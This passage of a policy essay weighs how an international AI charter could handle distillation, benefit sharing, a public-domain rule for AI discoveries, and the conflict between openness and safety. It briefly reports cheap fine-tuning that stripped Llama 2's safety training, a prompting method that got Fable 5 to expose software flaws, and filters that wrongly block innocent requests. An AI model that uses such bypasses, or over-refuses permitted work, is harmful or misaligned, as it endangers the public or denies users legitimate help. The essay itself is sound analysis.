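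Guidance might be enough for sharing test results, but it is less likely to be enough for a long pause, because private plaintiffs can sue even if the agencies approve, and a letter from an American agency would not bind a European court. A charter could avoid this problem by giving the decision to public authorities. Felstead notes that if a statute ordered developers to stop at certain thresholds, obeying it would plainly not be a conspiracy. Each state that joined the charter would pass such a law, so companies would not need to agree on a pause among themselves. They would still have to discuss incidents and tests, and the charter could protect those talks if officials received the minutes, new companies could attend, and nobody discussed prices or customers.

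### The distillation dispute

A leading company can also lose its advantage when others copy its model. In distillation, a developer sends a stronger model many questions, collects the answers, and trains its own model to answer the same way. The developer doesn't need to see the stronger model's weights or code.

In 2026 the US government accused Chinese AI companies of distilling American models. Distillation is common and not in itself illegal, though OpenAI and Anthropic restrict customers from using their models to build competing ones. *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals as chip curbs bite* (Reuters, 2026) draws on more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, company disclosures, job advertisements and government documents, and describes increasingly sophisticated distillation methods. China hopes these methods will offset tighter American limits on its access to chips.

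The value of a ban would depend on how much of China's progress comes from copying. If distillation explains most of it, then American controls on chip exports look more effective than the quality of Chinese models would suggest, and stopping the copying would restore the American lead. If it explains only part, a ban would hurt Chinese companies less and achieve less. The documents Reuters reviewed show that the practice is widespread, but it is hard to tell from them how good the models would have been without it.

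A charter's position on distillation would depend on which monopoly it was trying to prevent. Someone worried about market dominance or sole possession might welcome distillation, because it lets poorer developers catch up without a trillion-dollar training run. They might also want competition authorities to examine contracts that forbid customers to build a competitor. American developers trained their models on other people's writing, often without permission, which weakens their moral case against distillation, if not their legal one.

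Anyone who wants a safety monopoly has to see distillation as a leak. It shortens the lead that was supposed to allow a pause, and the copied model may lack the original's safeguards. Distillation can also have military uses. Reuters' *Chinese military researchers tap US AI models to train defence systems* (2026), based on more than 80 papers and patents, reports that researchers used outputs from OpenAI's and Anthropic's models to train systems for China's defence.

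A complete ban on distillation would be difficult to enforce, since a copier's questions look much like any other customer's and can be spread over thousands of accounts. It would also give existing leaders a permanent advantage. A more balanced clause might allow distillation for models below the charter's danger threshold, perhaps for a fee, and require every model above it to pass the same audits, distilled or not. The clause would also have to cover models that companies keep for themselves. Otherwise, a leader that feared copying could prevent it by withdrawing its best system from sale, and would then have sole possession of a system that no outsider could examine.

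## Public-domain access and the sharing of benefits

Anti-monopoly rules stop an owner of superintelligence from shutting out competitors, but most countries have no developer that could compete. Ghana, for example, has no frontier AI developer and is unlikely to get one soon. Ghanaians' gains from superintelligence would depend on what its owners shared, on what terms, and whether they could withdraw it.

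### Five things to share

Proposals often promise to share "benefits" without saying which. The word covers at least five things.

| What the owner shares | What a country without a frontier developer gets | What it still needs | Can the owner take it back? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discoveries | Formulas, designs, methods and proofs | Factories, laboratories, trained people | No, once they are public |
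| Products | Finished medicines, batteries, machines | Money, unless they are gifts, and a way to distribute them | It can stop future supply |
| Use of the model | Answers to its own questions | An internet connection and people who can act on the answers | Yes, at any time |
| Model weights | A model it can run and alter without asking | Chips, electricity, engineers | No |
| Money | Whatever others are willing to sell | A government that spends it well | It can stop future payments |

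Published discoveries last longest, but their value is easy to overrate. Moderna promised in 2020 not to enforce its Covid-19 vaccine patents during the pandemic, and the vaccine's genetic sequence soon became public. The World Health Organization then backed a South African effort to copy it. Moderna did not help, and the Cape Town company Afrigen made its first small laboratory batches only in early 2022, more than a year after rich countries had begun vaccinating. Even then, it had no vaccine ready for patients. Afrigen had the formula and skilled staff, but it lacked the manufacturing know-how and a large factory.

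Weights have a similar problem. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up about 1,000 gigabytes. An H100 chip holds 80 gigabytes, so loading the model takes thirteen chips, and serving a whole country would take far more. If the Forethought project released a model's weights, a non-member country would have to rent foreign machines to run the model, because it could not buy such chips.

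Paid use of a model needs much less equipment, and it lets a country work on problems that interest nobody else, such as a blight on a local crop. But the owner can read the questions, raise the price or close the account. Money is the most flexible of the five as long as somebody will sell, so it doesn't help a government if the owner of the only superintelligence refuses to serve it.

### What the Forethought draft would share

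Besides trade and paid use of some models, the Forethought draft offers countries in good standing 10% of the project's equity, half of it divided equally among them and half by population. Suppose the project made a profit of $1 trillion in a year, paid it all out, and 190 countries with 8 billion people qualified. Each country would receive about $260 million from the equal half, plus about $6 per inhabitant from the half divided by population. The total would be roughly $26,000 for each of Tuvalu's 10,000 people and $6.40 for each person in India. The equal half might give many small states a reason to cooperate, but it would do little for most of the world's poor.

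A share of profit also depends on the project making a profit. The project might spend everything it earned on the next training run and pay out nothing for years. Members could vote to transfer the project's intellectual property to a private company, which would then collect the income. A share of revenue would be harder to avoid, but the project would have to pay it even in years when it made a loss.

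The other terms are vaguer. Forethought's outline mentions "cheap" access to models, but the treaty text promises only the ability to buy access, and only to models that the project chooses to open. Members also commit to give "a fair share of newly-valuable resources". The draft doesn't define these resources, which might include asteroid metals or deserts that become valuable for solar power. It is unclear whether a country that owned such a desert would have to share it.

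The project keeps the intellectual property in its work, so none of this is a public-domain rule. A chemist in Nairobi could buy the project's new battery but might need the project's permission to make one. Intelsat, the satellite organisation on which Forethought modelled its plan, was more open with its members. *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* notes that the original Intelsat shared all its technical information with them, and suggests that an AGI version might share only some, without giving any one member the complete model weights.

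### The seabed and the high seas

The most ambitious sharing rule in force covers the deep seabed. The United Nations' *Principles Governing the Area*, part of the 1982 Law of the Sea Convention, makes the seabed beyond national jurisdiction and the minerals in it "the common heritage of mankind", which no state or company may claim. The International Seabed Authority acts for humanity and must provide for "equitable sharing" of the financial benefits, with special regard for developing countries. The convention also gave the Authority its own mining company, the Enterprise. States had to finance the Enterprise's first mine, and private miners had to sell it their technology on fair terms if it could not buy the equivalent elsewhere.

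Rich countries objected to these terms, and the United States refused to sign. States revised them in the 1994 *Agreement Relating to the Implementation of Part XI* (Centre for International Law). The agreement cancelled the duty to finance the Enterprise and required seabed mining to follow "sound commercial principles". The Enterprise and developing countries would have to seek technology on the open market or through joint ventures. If they failed, the Authority could ask miners to cooperate in ways that protected the miners' patents. UNCLOS Debate's *Technology Transfer* uses this change to reassure American sceptics that the convention no longer requires anyone to hand over technology.

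These concessions brought in most industrial countries but not the United States. The Policy Center for the New South judges that the compromises left the original vision "largely unfulfilled". That may blame the text too much, since mining on land stayed cheaper for decades and there was no seabed income to share. But there are still no rules for commercial mining, and the Authority's council put them off again in July 2026, according to Eco-Business' *UN regulator delays deep-sea mining rules, extends disputed exploration deal*.

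Meanwhile the United States has begun to license commercial recovery of the minerals in the Pacific outside the Authority, according to Mathlouthi's *The plume carries no flag* (2026). The leading applicant was still waiting for a commercial permit in November, with a decision due by mid-December, Marine Technology News reported in *The Metals Company Hopes for US Seabed Mining Permit Decision Next Month* (2026). Mathlouthi argues that duties to prevent pollution bind even states outside the convention, because they are part of customary international law, and that they can be separated from the bargain over who gets the minerals. If AI law developed the same way, some of a charter's safety duties might eventually bind states that never joined. Its sharing clause probably would not, so the countries with the most to share would have to agree to it.

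AI discoveries are easier to share than seabed minerals because any number of factories can use the same formula, whereas only one company can take a given lump of manganese. But nobody owned the seabed in 1982, while an AI discovery starts out with a company that can keep it secret.

The high seas treaty of 2023, in force since January 2026, covers the genes of marine organisms found beyond national waters, a resource somewhat like knowledge. Parties must ensure that samples and genetic sequences go into public repositories and databases within three years of the start of their use, or as soon as they become available. Companies may still patent what they make from them. To share monetary benefits, each developed country initially pays a yearly sum equal to half its contribution to the treaty's budget. The sums are small, but they are due whether or not anyone reports a profit or proves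 that a particular cream or drug came from a particular sponge.

### Medicines and the pandemic agreement

A 2001 declaration in Doha confirmed that governments may issue compulsory licences for medicines to protect public health. These licences were of little use to countries with no drug factories, so in 2003 the World Trade Organization agreed that one country could issue a licence for export to another. Rwanda announced in July 2007 that it would import an HIV drug from Canada this way, and the first shipment arrived in September 2008. Hardly any country has used the procedure since. Countries with their own factories have done better. Brazil, for example, won large price cuts from drug companies by threatening to license their patents.

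The WHO Pandemic Agreement is meant to secure supplies in advance. Countries would quickly share samples and genetic sequences of dangerous pathogens, and manufacturers would share the resulting products. Article 12 (reproduced in "The World and Japan" Database, 2025) sets a target for each participating manufacturer to give WHO access to 20% of its vaccines, treatments and tests as it makes them during a pandemic emergency. At least half of that must be donated, and the rest is sold at affordable prices. The products go where the health risk and need are greatest. This is the most exact sharing formula in any of these regimes, and it covers finished products, which countries without factories can use.

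The WHO Pandemic Agreement is not yet in force. The World Health Assembly adopted it in May 2025 (WHO, 2025), but CIDRAP's *World Health Assembly adopts Pandemic Agreement, ups funding for WHO* explains that states cannot sign it until they finish an annex detailing pathogen access and benefit sharing, and that it then needs 60 ratifications. Negotiators missed their May 2026 deadline for the annex. After another round of talks in November, WHO's *Member States reiterate commitment to finalize Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex* (2026) gave May 2027 as the new target. The United States, home to several of the largest vaccine makers, left WHO in January 2026.

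Buder (2026), in *PABS Annex to the WHO Pandemic Agreement*, describes a disagreement between the negotiators. African countries want the states that supply pathogens to keep control of the samples and raw data, and want users to accept binding duties early. The European Union would instead connect existing laboratories and databases under common rules, with more flexible access. Both plans include legally binding contracts and give each sample a permanent identifier so officials can trace it. More than 80 countries proposed standard contracts in December 2025. The EU and other industrialised countries replied that imposing the full terms on every researcher from the start would slow science and drive users to other sources.

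Love (2026), in *WHO PABS Annex Negotiations*, argues that tracking who used which sequence may be technically impractical, and that governments have more reliable power over a manufacturer when it asks permission to sell a product. They could avoid part of this dispute by attaching the duty to share at that point, whatever data the manufacturer used. This argument seems even more persuasive for AI, because a company could easily deny that a model had suggested a molecule but could not sell the drug without a regulator's approval.

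Technology transfer was the last point in dispute before the pandemic agreement was adopted, according to Governing Pandemics Snapshot (2025). Some countries wanted it to be strictly voluntary, and others wanted stronger obligations. The final text calls for transfer "as mutually agreed", which a footnote defines as "willingly undertaken". States have thus negotiated over compulsory transfer of know-how twice, for seabed mining and for vaccines, and agreed to a voluntary version both times. A charter's drafters should expect the same dispute, and would be wise not to make the rest of the charter depend on securing compulsory transfer.

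### The human genome

The public project to sequence the human genome had the strongest release rule. At a meeting in Bermuda in 1996, its leaders agreed to put any stretch of DNA longer than about 1,000 letters online within 24 hours, free for anyone to use. The main funders, including the US government and Britain's Wellcome Trust, made rapid release a condition of funding, so the project did not need a treaty.

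A private competitor, Celera, sequenced the genome at the same time and sold access to its data. In 2013 the economist Heidi Williams reported that there was later 20 to 30% less research and product development on genes that Celera sequenced first, which stayed under its contract terms for up to two years, than on genes that were public from the start. The gap persisted after the data became free. But Williams and Bhaven Sampat later found that gene patents had, on average, no measurable effect on subsequent innovation. One difference is that patented discoveries are published. Together, the two studies support a duty to disclose discoveries quickly more strongly than a ban on patents.

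### A model clause

A public-domain clause that drew on these regimes might read as follows, with "frontier system" meaning an AI above whatever danger threshold the charter sets:

1. A covered discovery is a design, formula, method, proof or scientific finding that the operator of a frontier system, or a company it controls, obtains mainly by using that system.
2. Within ninety days of confirming a covered discovery, the operator deposits it with an international registry, along with the know-how that a skilled person would need to use it.
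3. The registry publishes the deposit as soon as the operator agrees, and after two years at the latest. If public money paid for most of the work, it publishes at once.
4. After publication, anyone may use the discovery without permission or payment. The operator gives up any patent on it, and nobody else may patent it after the date of deposit.
5. A state may give whoever pays for legally required safety trials up to five years of exclusive use of the trial results, provided that they license manufacturers to supply poor countries.
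6. The registry may hold back a discovery only under the charter's rules on dangerous knowledge.

The first paragraph excludes discoveries that customers make with a rented model. A drug company would be unlikely to pay for a frontier model if it had to give away everything it found, and compulsory licensing could deal with the most important cases. An operator might exploit this exclusion by running its best work through a friendly customer, so the registry would need the power to check who paid whom. If the charter also barred operators from developing products, the clause would mostly apply to basic science.

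Requiring operators to give up patents on AI discoveries works better as a condition of the permit to run a frontier system than as a change to patent law. World trade rules generally require states to offer patents in every field of technology, so a government that refused them for AI discoveries to comply with a charter might violate those rules. Under a permit condition, the operator agrees to give up its own rights, and the state does not have to refuse patents.

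Suppose a frontier model designs a drug for drug-resistant tuberculosis. The operator deposits the molecule, the recipe for making it and the laboratory results. Nobody yet knows whether the drug is safe in people, and trials can cost hundreds of millions of dollars. No company would pay for them if its competitors could use the results the next day, which is why the fifth paragraph exists. American law already protects a new drug's trial data for five years, even if the drug has no patent. Ghana might never make the drug itself, but an Indian factory could make it under licence and sell it to Ghana cheaply. Regulators could also help enforce the clause, along the lines Love suggests, by refusing to approve any drug that the operator had not deposited.

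A new battery material would be harder. Manufacturers generally don't need a regulator's approval to use a new cathode, so officials would have no obvious occasion to ask where it came from. Competitors could buy the battery and analyse its composition, but they might not learn the furnace temperatures and coatings that make it work. Those are the know-how in the second paragraph, and an operator would be tempted to deposit an accurate recipe that left them out. The registry could pay an independent laboratory to follow the recipe and refuse the deposit if the material didn't match its description. That would be slow and expensive, so the registry might test a random sample of deposits and fine operators heavily for failures.

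The battery could also hurt countries that the clause is supposed to help. If it used sodium instead of lithium, Chile would lose export income. The 1994 seabed agreement provided for a fund to help developing countries whose mining exports suffer from seabed production, financed only by payments from miners and voluntary gifts. A charter could create a similar fund, paid for by operators, though it would be difficult to show how much of a fall in lithium's price was due to one discovery.

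A mathematical proof is the easiest case. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. Alpöge found it with the company's AI, Claude, according to Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (2026). The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. Lean's community certified it as correct the next day in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Alpöge published the full proof although no charter required it and the clause would have allowed Anthropic to withhold it for two years.

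Anthropic had little reason to hold back the Riemann proof. Nobody can patent a theorem, and a secret proof would have brought the company no fame. The owner of a profitable battery would have more reason to withhold it, so the proof is weak evidence that companies will publish discoveries they could sell. It does show how easily some knowledge can spread, since a mathematician in Accra can check the result with a computer and needs no factory. But no person could read 17 million lines, and a certificate shows that the theorem is true without explaining why. A version of 76,000 lines followed on 25 November, and computer checks confirmed it too, according to Michael Rubinstein's *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). For proofs, the know-how in the second paragraph should include an explanation that specialists can follow. Anyone who wants Claude's help with the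 next conjecture still depends on Anthropic for access.

### Who pays for free discoveries

One objection is that companies won't pay for research if competitors can use the results for free. Patents exist to solve this problem, and a clause that removed the financial reward they provide without replacing it could leave fewer discoveries to share.

How serious this is depends on which costs the reward has to cover. If a model can propose a thousand new materials in an afternoon, each additional idea costs little, and twenty years of monopoly would be a very generous reward for it. Training the model is expensive, but an operator can recover that cost by selling use of the model, which the clause doesn't restrict. Companies will still need some protection to recover the costs of testing and manufacturing.

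Delayed release keeps part of the old reward. If a discovery would bring in a steady income, and income loses value at a yearly rate r because people prefer money sooner, then d years of exclusive use are worth this fraction of a twenty-year patent:

(1 − e<sup>−rd</sup>) / (1 − e<sup>−20r</sup>).

At r = 10%, two years of exclusivity are worth about 21% of a full patent. If discoveries quickly became obsolete, r would be higher, and at 50% a year, two years would be worth about 63%. Replacing a patent with a short delay would therefore cost inventors less when progress is rapid, although the public would also lose more by waiting two years. The calculation overstates the value of a delay for products that take years to reach the market. A drug that is still in trials earns nothing in its first two years, so the delay alone would not pay for it.

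Prizes can reward an inventor without any delay. In 1839 the French government gave Louis Daguerre a pension for his method of photography and made it free to use. Deciding how much to pay is difficult. In 1998 the economist Michael Kremer proposed that the government auction the patent to find out what companies think it is worth, pay the inventor more than that price, and put the invention in the public domain. The government would sometimes let the winner buy the patent, so that companies have a reason to bid what they think it is worth. If bidders valued a battery patent at $2 billion, for example, states might pay $3 billion and put the invention in the public domain nine times out of ten. The method works badly when only one company understands the invention or could use it, which may often be true of discoveries by a superintelligence.

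Public funding is simpler, because whoever pays for research can set the terms, as the funders of the genome project did. The pandemic agreement requires each party to have a policy on the conditions it attaches to public research money for pandemic products, such as affordable prices and licences for manufacturers in developing countries, though each party decides what the policy is. Forethought's project would raise much of its money from governments, so its members would have little basis for the usual argument that inventors need a monopoly to recover their costs. They could still argue that income from patents would pay for the next training run.

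Windfall commitments are promises by companies, made before they are rich, to give away part of any enormous profits. They don't fund research directly. *The Windfall Clause* (2020), by Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues, sets out the idea with an illustrative scale that works like income tax. A company would give nothing on profits up to 0.1% of world output, 1% of profits between 0.1% and 1%, 20% of those between 1% and 10%, and half of anything above that. With world output at about $120 trillion, a company that made $1 trillion would give $8.8 billion, far less than the $100 billion that Forethought's 10% would yield. One that made $3 trillion would give about $371 billion, more than Forethought's share. The commitment should be easy to sign because it costs a company almost nothing until it is more profitable than any company has ever been.

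A promise to share profits is also easy to abandon, because investors can renegotiate it just as it starts to look expensive. OpenAI, for example, once capped its investors' returns and promised anything above the cap to the nonprofit that controlled it, but it dropped the cap when it restructured in October 2025. Zvi Mowshowitz's blog post *OpenAI Moves To Complete Potentially The Largest Theft In Human History* cites an estimate that the cap would have limited investors to about $272 billion. It also quotes a scenario, based on the economist Anton Korinek's models, in which OpenAI is worth $30.9 trillion and investors would have kept less than 1% of that under the cap. The nonprofit, now the OpenAI Foundation, instead received about 26% of the shares, which would be worth about $8 trillion in that scenario. The same post notes that the Foundation plans to spend some of its money on open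 health datasets and on funding scientists.

A charter could prevent companies from backing out of sharing their windfall by obliging each state to collect it from its own companies and pay it into an international fund. The host states would then be tempted to back out instead, so they would have to commit before they knew how much they stood to lose. *Should we make grand deals about post-AGI outcomes?* suggests that the start of an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself, may be the last chance to make such a commitment. The United States could reasonably expect to pay more into the fund than it received, and would probably want something in return, such as other countries' agreement to the limits on training.

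## When sharing conflicts with safety

Governments have exchanged restraint for benefits before. Under Article II of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, states without nuclear weapons promise not to make or acquire them. In return, Article IV recognises their "inalienable right" to peaceful nuclear energy and provides for the fullest possible exchange of equipment, materials and information. A charter could similarly offer medicines, materials and the use of safe models to countries that give up training superintelligence.

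The nuclear bargain relies on a physical difference between civilian and military uses. Most power reactors run on uranium enriched to 3–5%, while a bomb typically needs about 90%. Inspectors can weigh uranium, seal it and notice when some is missing, and a supplier can stop delivering fuel. Even so, India made its 1974 nuclear device with plutonium from a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful research.

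The same AI model weights can help design a vaccine or a pathogen. A thief can also copy them and leave the original in place, so nothing goes missing as it would if plutonium were stolen. Chips are more like uranium, and the MIRI draft by Scher and colleagues applies the nuclear bargain to them. Members may keep using AI chips if they accept inspection, much as states without nuclear weapons may run reactors.

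Article V of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty fits AI models better than the treaty's more famous parts. In the 1960s engineers hoped to dig canals and harbours with nuclear explosions, and Article V promised other countries the benefits at a low price, while the nuclear powers kept control of the explosive devices. No country ever received a harbour this way. A company that sells the use of an AI model but keeps the weights is following the same plan.

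### Why release is irreversible

Sharing conflicts with safety because the same discovery or model can be used to cure people or to kill them, and nobody can undo its publication. But if it stays secret, whoever decided to keep it secret has a monopoly on the knowledge, and outsiders may not know that the monopoly exists.

In February 2023 Meta offered the weights of its LLaMA model to researchers who applied for them. Within about a week someone had posted them online, and Meta could not get every copy taken down. Later that year Simon Lermen and colleagues spent less than $200 retraining LLaMA's successor, Llama 2, to ignore its safety training. A developer that publishes a model's weights therefore gives up control of both the model and its safeguards.

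A panel that is unsure whether to publish a discovery has reason to be cautious, because it can publish later but cannot withdraw what it has already published. That does not justify withholding everything, since waiting also does permanent harm. If a drug would save 1,000 lives a month, 12,000 people would die because of a year's delay.

Letting each discoverer decide whether to publish makes a mistake more likely. Suppose ten laboratories independently find the same dangerous method, and each has a 10% chance of wrongly judging it safe to publish. The chance that at least one publishes is 1 − 0.9<sup>10</sup>, or about 65%. The philosophers Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg call this the unilateralist's curse. Making the decision jointly would reduce the risk, but it would give one body control over what everybody else may know.

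### The MIRI draft's answer

Article VIII of the MIRI draft tries to stop dangerous knowledge from being produced at all. It restricts four kinds of research:

- methods that would make general-purpose AI much more capable, or much less costly in computing power to train;
- ways to train superintelligence outside monitored facilities, or to evade the limits on training;
- better ways to manufacture AI chips;
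- designs for faster or more efficient AI chips.

Research on particular applications is "permitted and encouraged" as long as it does not advance general abilities. The draft's examples include medical diagnosis, drug discovery, materials science and climate modelling. A Research Controls division, with a representative from each member state, sorts restricted research into two classes. Controlled research may continue if the researcher's government monitors it and lets the division review it. Prohibited research must stop, and members may not fund it, host it or help anyone else with it. The draft gives no test for which class a project belongs in.

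Suppose a hospital researcher in Lisbon is training a model to read scans, which the draft permits. She discovers a method that halves the computation needed to train any model. The draft may restrict her discovery, depending on whether halving counts as a "dramatic" reduction. If the division prohibits the method, she can publish her scan reader but not explain how she trained it, so other hospitals cannot reproduce it. Article IX requires each state to set up a secure system for reporting and containing accidental discoveries like hers.

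Scher and colleagues concede that restricting research is "controversial and normally a bad idea", but argue that a limit on computing power would not hold without such restrictions, because better algorithms let developers do more with the same chips. The usual threefold yearly gain in efficiency would give inspectors some warning, but a sudden invention might not. A design unlike today's AI could need far less computing power from the start, so a small group could work on it with ordinary hardware, out of the inspectors' sight.

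This argument is convincing for anyone who already accepts a ban, since lowering the cap every year to compensate would catch more and more harmless work. It is less convincing for a licensing treaty, because auditors could respond to a better algorithm by testing smaller models.

Under Article XIII, the treaty's technical body may test any model that a developer trains within the limits, and uses the results to decide whether the limits need to change. Governments may learn which tests it ran and may get a summary. The details are "secret by default", as MIRI puts it, and the head of the technical body can release them only if doing so may be necessary to reduce the chance of human extinction.

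Some of this secrecy is justified, because testers may discover a way of prompting an old model that makes it much more capable, and publishing that would let anyone do the same. But the rule would also cover a test showing that a medical model gives worse advice to women, which is not plausibly an extinction risk. The article does not even entitle developers to the results for their own models.

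The secrecy is also uneven. Article X requires the technical body to give the United States and China all information relevant to compliance, unfiltered. They would apparently see detailed results about everyone's models, while other members got summaries. Scher and colleagues note that the International Atomic Energy Agency has a confidentiality rule and still publishes regular, detailed reports. A charter could go further and have inspectors publish test results by default, withholding only the parts that would help somebody misuse a model.

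### Objections from scientific freedom

The American precedent for Article VIII is the Atomic Energy Act of 1946. It made all information about building atomic weapons secret unless the government decided otherwise, even if a private citizen worked it out alone. Lawyers call this the "born secret" doctrine. In 1979 the government used it to stop the magazine *The Progressive* from printing an article on how a hydrogen bomb works. The author had pieced the explanation together from unclassified sources and interviews. A judge blocked publication for about six months, until a newspaper printed a letter with much the same information and the government dropped the case. No court has settled whether the doctrine violates the constitutional right to free speech.

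The *Progressive* case also suggests that secrecy fails when someone can work out the secret from public sources, because others can do the same, and AI will make that easier. A born-secret rule would also be harder to apply to algorithms than to bombs, because the researcher in Lisbon could easily discover a better way to train AI while working on something else, and few people discover a bomb design that way.

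Google's researchers introduced the transformer in a 2017 paper on machine translation. Under Article VIII, that would have looked like research on a particular application until it turned out to improve nearly every area of AI. Regulators might therefore let the most important discoveries through, or restrict much ordinary work to avoid that. Safety research is also hard to separate from research that makes AI more capable. Training models on human feedback began partly as a way to make them follow people's wishes, and it also made chatbots useful enough to sell.

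Secrecy can also leave mistakes in place. Until 1996 the United States treated strong encryption as a military export, so American companies weakened the versions they sold abroad. In 2015 researchers found that attackers could still trick many browsers into using the weak version. Long after the restriction had stopped serving its purpose, it was still endangering Americans as well as foreigners.

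International law gives scientists some protection. The UN covenant on economic, social and cultural rights commits its parties, including China, to respect "the freedom indispensable for scientific research". Governments can still restrict research, and already forbid dangerous experiments, but the covenant supports requiring them to justify each restriction. The MIRI draft instead makes the researcher ask where the boundary is.

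Scher and colleagues also cite a gentler precedent, the 1975 conference at Asilomar, California, where biologists agreed on voluntary guidelines for recombinant DNA experiments, including a ban on cloning DNA from highly dangerous pathogens. Scientists may accept rules more readily when they help write them. But those biologists did not have investors waiting for a trillion-dollar product, and a voluntary rule would probably not restrain the companies now leading in AI.

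### Options between publication and secrecy

A developer that sells access to a model but keeps the weights can watch for misuse and fix weak safeguards. It can also sell the same model with different safeguards to different customers. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), both products use the same underlying model. Anyone can use Fable, which has strong safeguards on cybersecurity and biology. Organisations doing beneficial work in those fields can apply for Mythos.

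Anthropic's programme for vetted security professionals has three levels of access. Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) explains that this is because the same skill lets a defender find and repair a flaw and lets an attacker exploit it. Anthropic's generally available models block most cybersecurity work, which protects the public but would hinder somebody securing a hospital's network.

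Any filter of this kind also blocks some innocent requests. If one request in 10,000 came from an attacker, and a filter caught 99% of those but wrongly blocked 1% of the rest, it would block about a hundred innocent requests for every harmful one. In August 2026 Anthropic cut Fable 5's biology blocks by about 85% to reduce such mistakes, but still blocked work such as virology and toxicology, as Constantin (2026) reported in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards*. A vaccine researcher who studies viruses would still need special access.

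Events in June 2026 tested how reliable this kind of access is. Amazon's researchers found a prompting method that got Fable 5 to identify software flaws and, in one case, to provide a way to exploit them. On 12 June the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend foreign nationals' access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic disabled both models for every customer, according to Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026). The order included Anthropic's own foreign employees, DW reported. The government lifted the order on 30 June.

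Anthropic brought the models back with a filter that blocks Amazon's technique in over 99% of cases (Poireault, 2026, *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails*). If the figure were exactly 99% and each attempt were independent, an attacker who tried a hundred times would have a 63% chance of getting through at least once. Anthropic expects that anything that gets through would not be detailed enough to help an attacker, and it can close the accounts of people who keep trying. The new filter wrongly flags more routine programming.

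The repair was possible only because Anthropic still controlled the weights. But the same control let the US government cut off users worldwide for nearly three weeks. Before lifting the order, the government approved Mythos 5 for a group of American organisations that operate or defend critical infrastructure. A power company in Peru may face the same attackers but had no way to apply. Anthropic asked for a legal process for blocking unsafe models that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts", according to EIN Presswire's *Did the US Order Anthropic to Suspend Claude Fable 5* (2026). A charter should hold a company's own vetting of users to the same standard.

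Developers who want to publish weights can first remove dangerous material from the training data, as the Chinese laboratory Moonshot did with Kimi K3.1 Pro. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the released version solved 81% of the tasks on Moonshot's own test of exploiting real software flaws, while a version trained on the dangerous material solved 90.5%. The previous model, Kimi K3, had solved 33.3%.

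The cut doubled the model's failure rate, from 9.5% to 19%. But it undid only about a sixth of the improvement since K3, which was already strong at hacking for an open-weight model. In tests published by NIST, the American standards agency, K3 outperformed GLM-5.2, the leading open-weight model in June. Hacking ability is probably hard to remove because it is so close to ordinary programming ability, and Moonshot wanted the model to program well.

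The method may work better in biology, where the dangerous facts are more specialised. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), Kyle O'Brien, Stephen Casper and colleagues removed material related to biological weapons from the training data of small models. The models resisted 10,000 steps of retraining on such material but could still use it if somebody put it in the prompt.

Moonshot wanted to avoid extending what freely available models can do. By its count, a rival open model from DeepSeek scored 85.7%, so an attacker gained little from Kimi's 81%. This comparison is sensible for a single release, but it could be dangerous as a general rule, because one careless developer would set a new standard for everyone else.

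Delaying a release can give defenders time to prepare. Moonshot offered K3.1 Pro through its own apps on 23 October and planned to publish the weights by 4 November, which left twelve days to watch how people used it. In 2019 OpenAI released GPT-2, an early language model, in stages over nine months. A delay is only useful if somebody uses the time, so a charter should require whoever asks for one to explain how the time will be used.

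The last option is to tell the people who can repair a flaw before telling everyone else. HAWK was a candidate for an American standard for digital signatures, which websites use to prove their identity. It was designed to resist quantum computers and had survived two years of expert review. Working with one researcher, Claude Mythos Preview found an attack on it in 60 hours, at a usage cost of about $100,000, according to Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026). For the smallest version of HAWK, the attack reduced the expected number of steps needed to recover a secret key from 2<sup>64</sup> to 2<sup>38</sup>, a factor of about 67 million.

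*Le modèle d'IA Claude Mythos d'Anthropic met en évidence une faiblesse* reports that Anthropic told HAWK's designers about the flaw in June and the public on 28 July, and that the designers withdrew HAWK from the competition. This was an easy case because nobody had deployed HAWK. Public review also worked as intended, since Claude could attack the design only because the designers had published it. Anthropic had shared advance copies of its findings with the US government and industry partners. If a signature scheme were already in use, the same early notice could give an intelligence agency several weeks to spy on everybody else. Anthropic asks what researchers should do when an AI finds a flaw in a system people already rely on.

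### A procedure for deciding

The public-domain clause in the previous section lets the registry withhold a discovery only under rules on dangerous knowledge. Those rules could make publication the default and require anyone who wants secrecy to prove that it is necessary.

| Stage | What happens | Time limit |
|---|---|---|
| Claim | The operator or a government asks for a restriction, names the harm it fears and explains why a milder restriction would fail | Before the discovery is due for deposit; it stays sealed during review |
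| Review | Five specialists with no stake in the result choose the mildest restriction that would prevent the harm | 30 days |
| Expiry | The restriction ends unless the claimant proves again that it is needed | 90 days if somebody can repair the weakness; one year if nobody can |
| Appeal | The discoverer, a member state or a public advocate can take the case to judges who may read the sealed file | At any time, with a decision in 30 days |

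The milder restrictions include the options already described, such as telling the people who can fix a problem before anyone else or limiting access to vetted users. The panel could also publish a result without the steps needed to reproduce it.

To decide whether to extend a restriction, the panel would compare two costs. Let H be the extra harm it expects if it publishes now instead of at the end of the extension. Let p be the chance that attackers find the discovery on their own in the meantime, and B the good that people lose by waiting. The panel should extend the restriction only if

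(1 − p) × H > B.

Nobody can measure these quantities exactly, but the formula identifies what the claimant has to show. It also explains why restrictions should expire. As capable AI spreads, p rises and secrecy protects people less, even if the discovery remains just as dangerous.

The panel might miss its deadline, especially when the mathematics is difficult. Mythos Preview needed about a week to find an attack on a weakened version of AES, the most widely used cipher of its kind, and two Anthropic researchers then spent nearly a month checking it. If the charter published every late case, a claimant with a real danger could lose because a reviewer was busy, but keeping them all secret would let governments hide findings by slowing the reviews. The charter could instead publish late cases except those where a mistake might kill many people, which would go straight to the appeal judges,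 still sealed.

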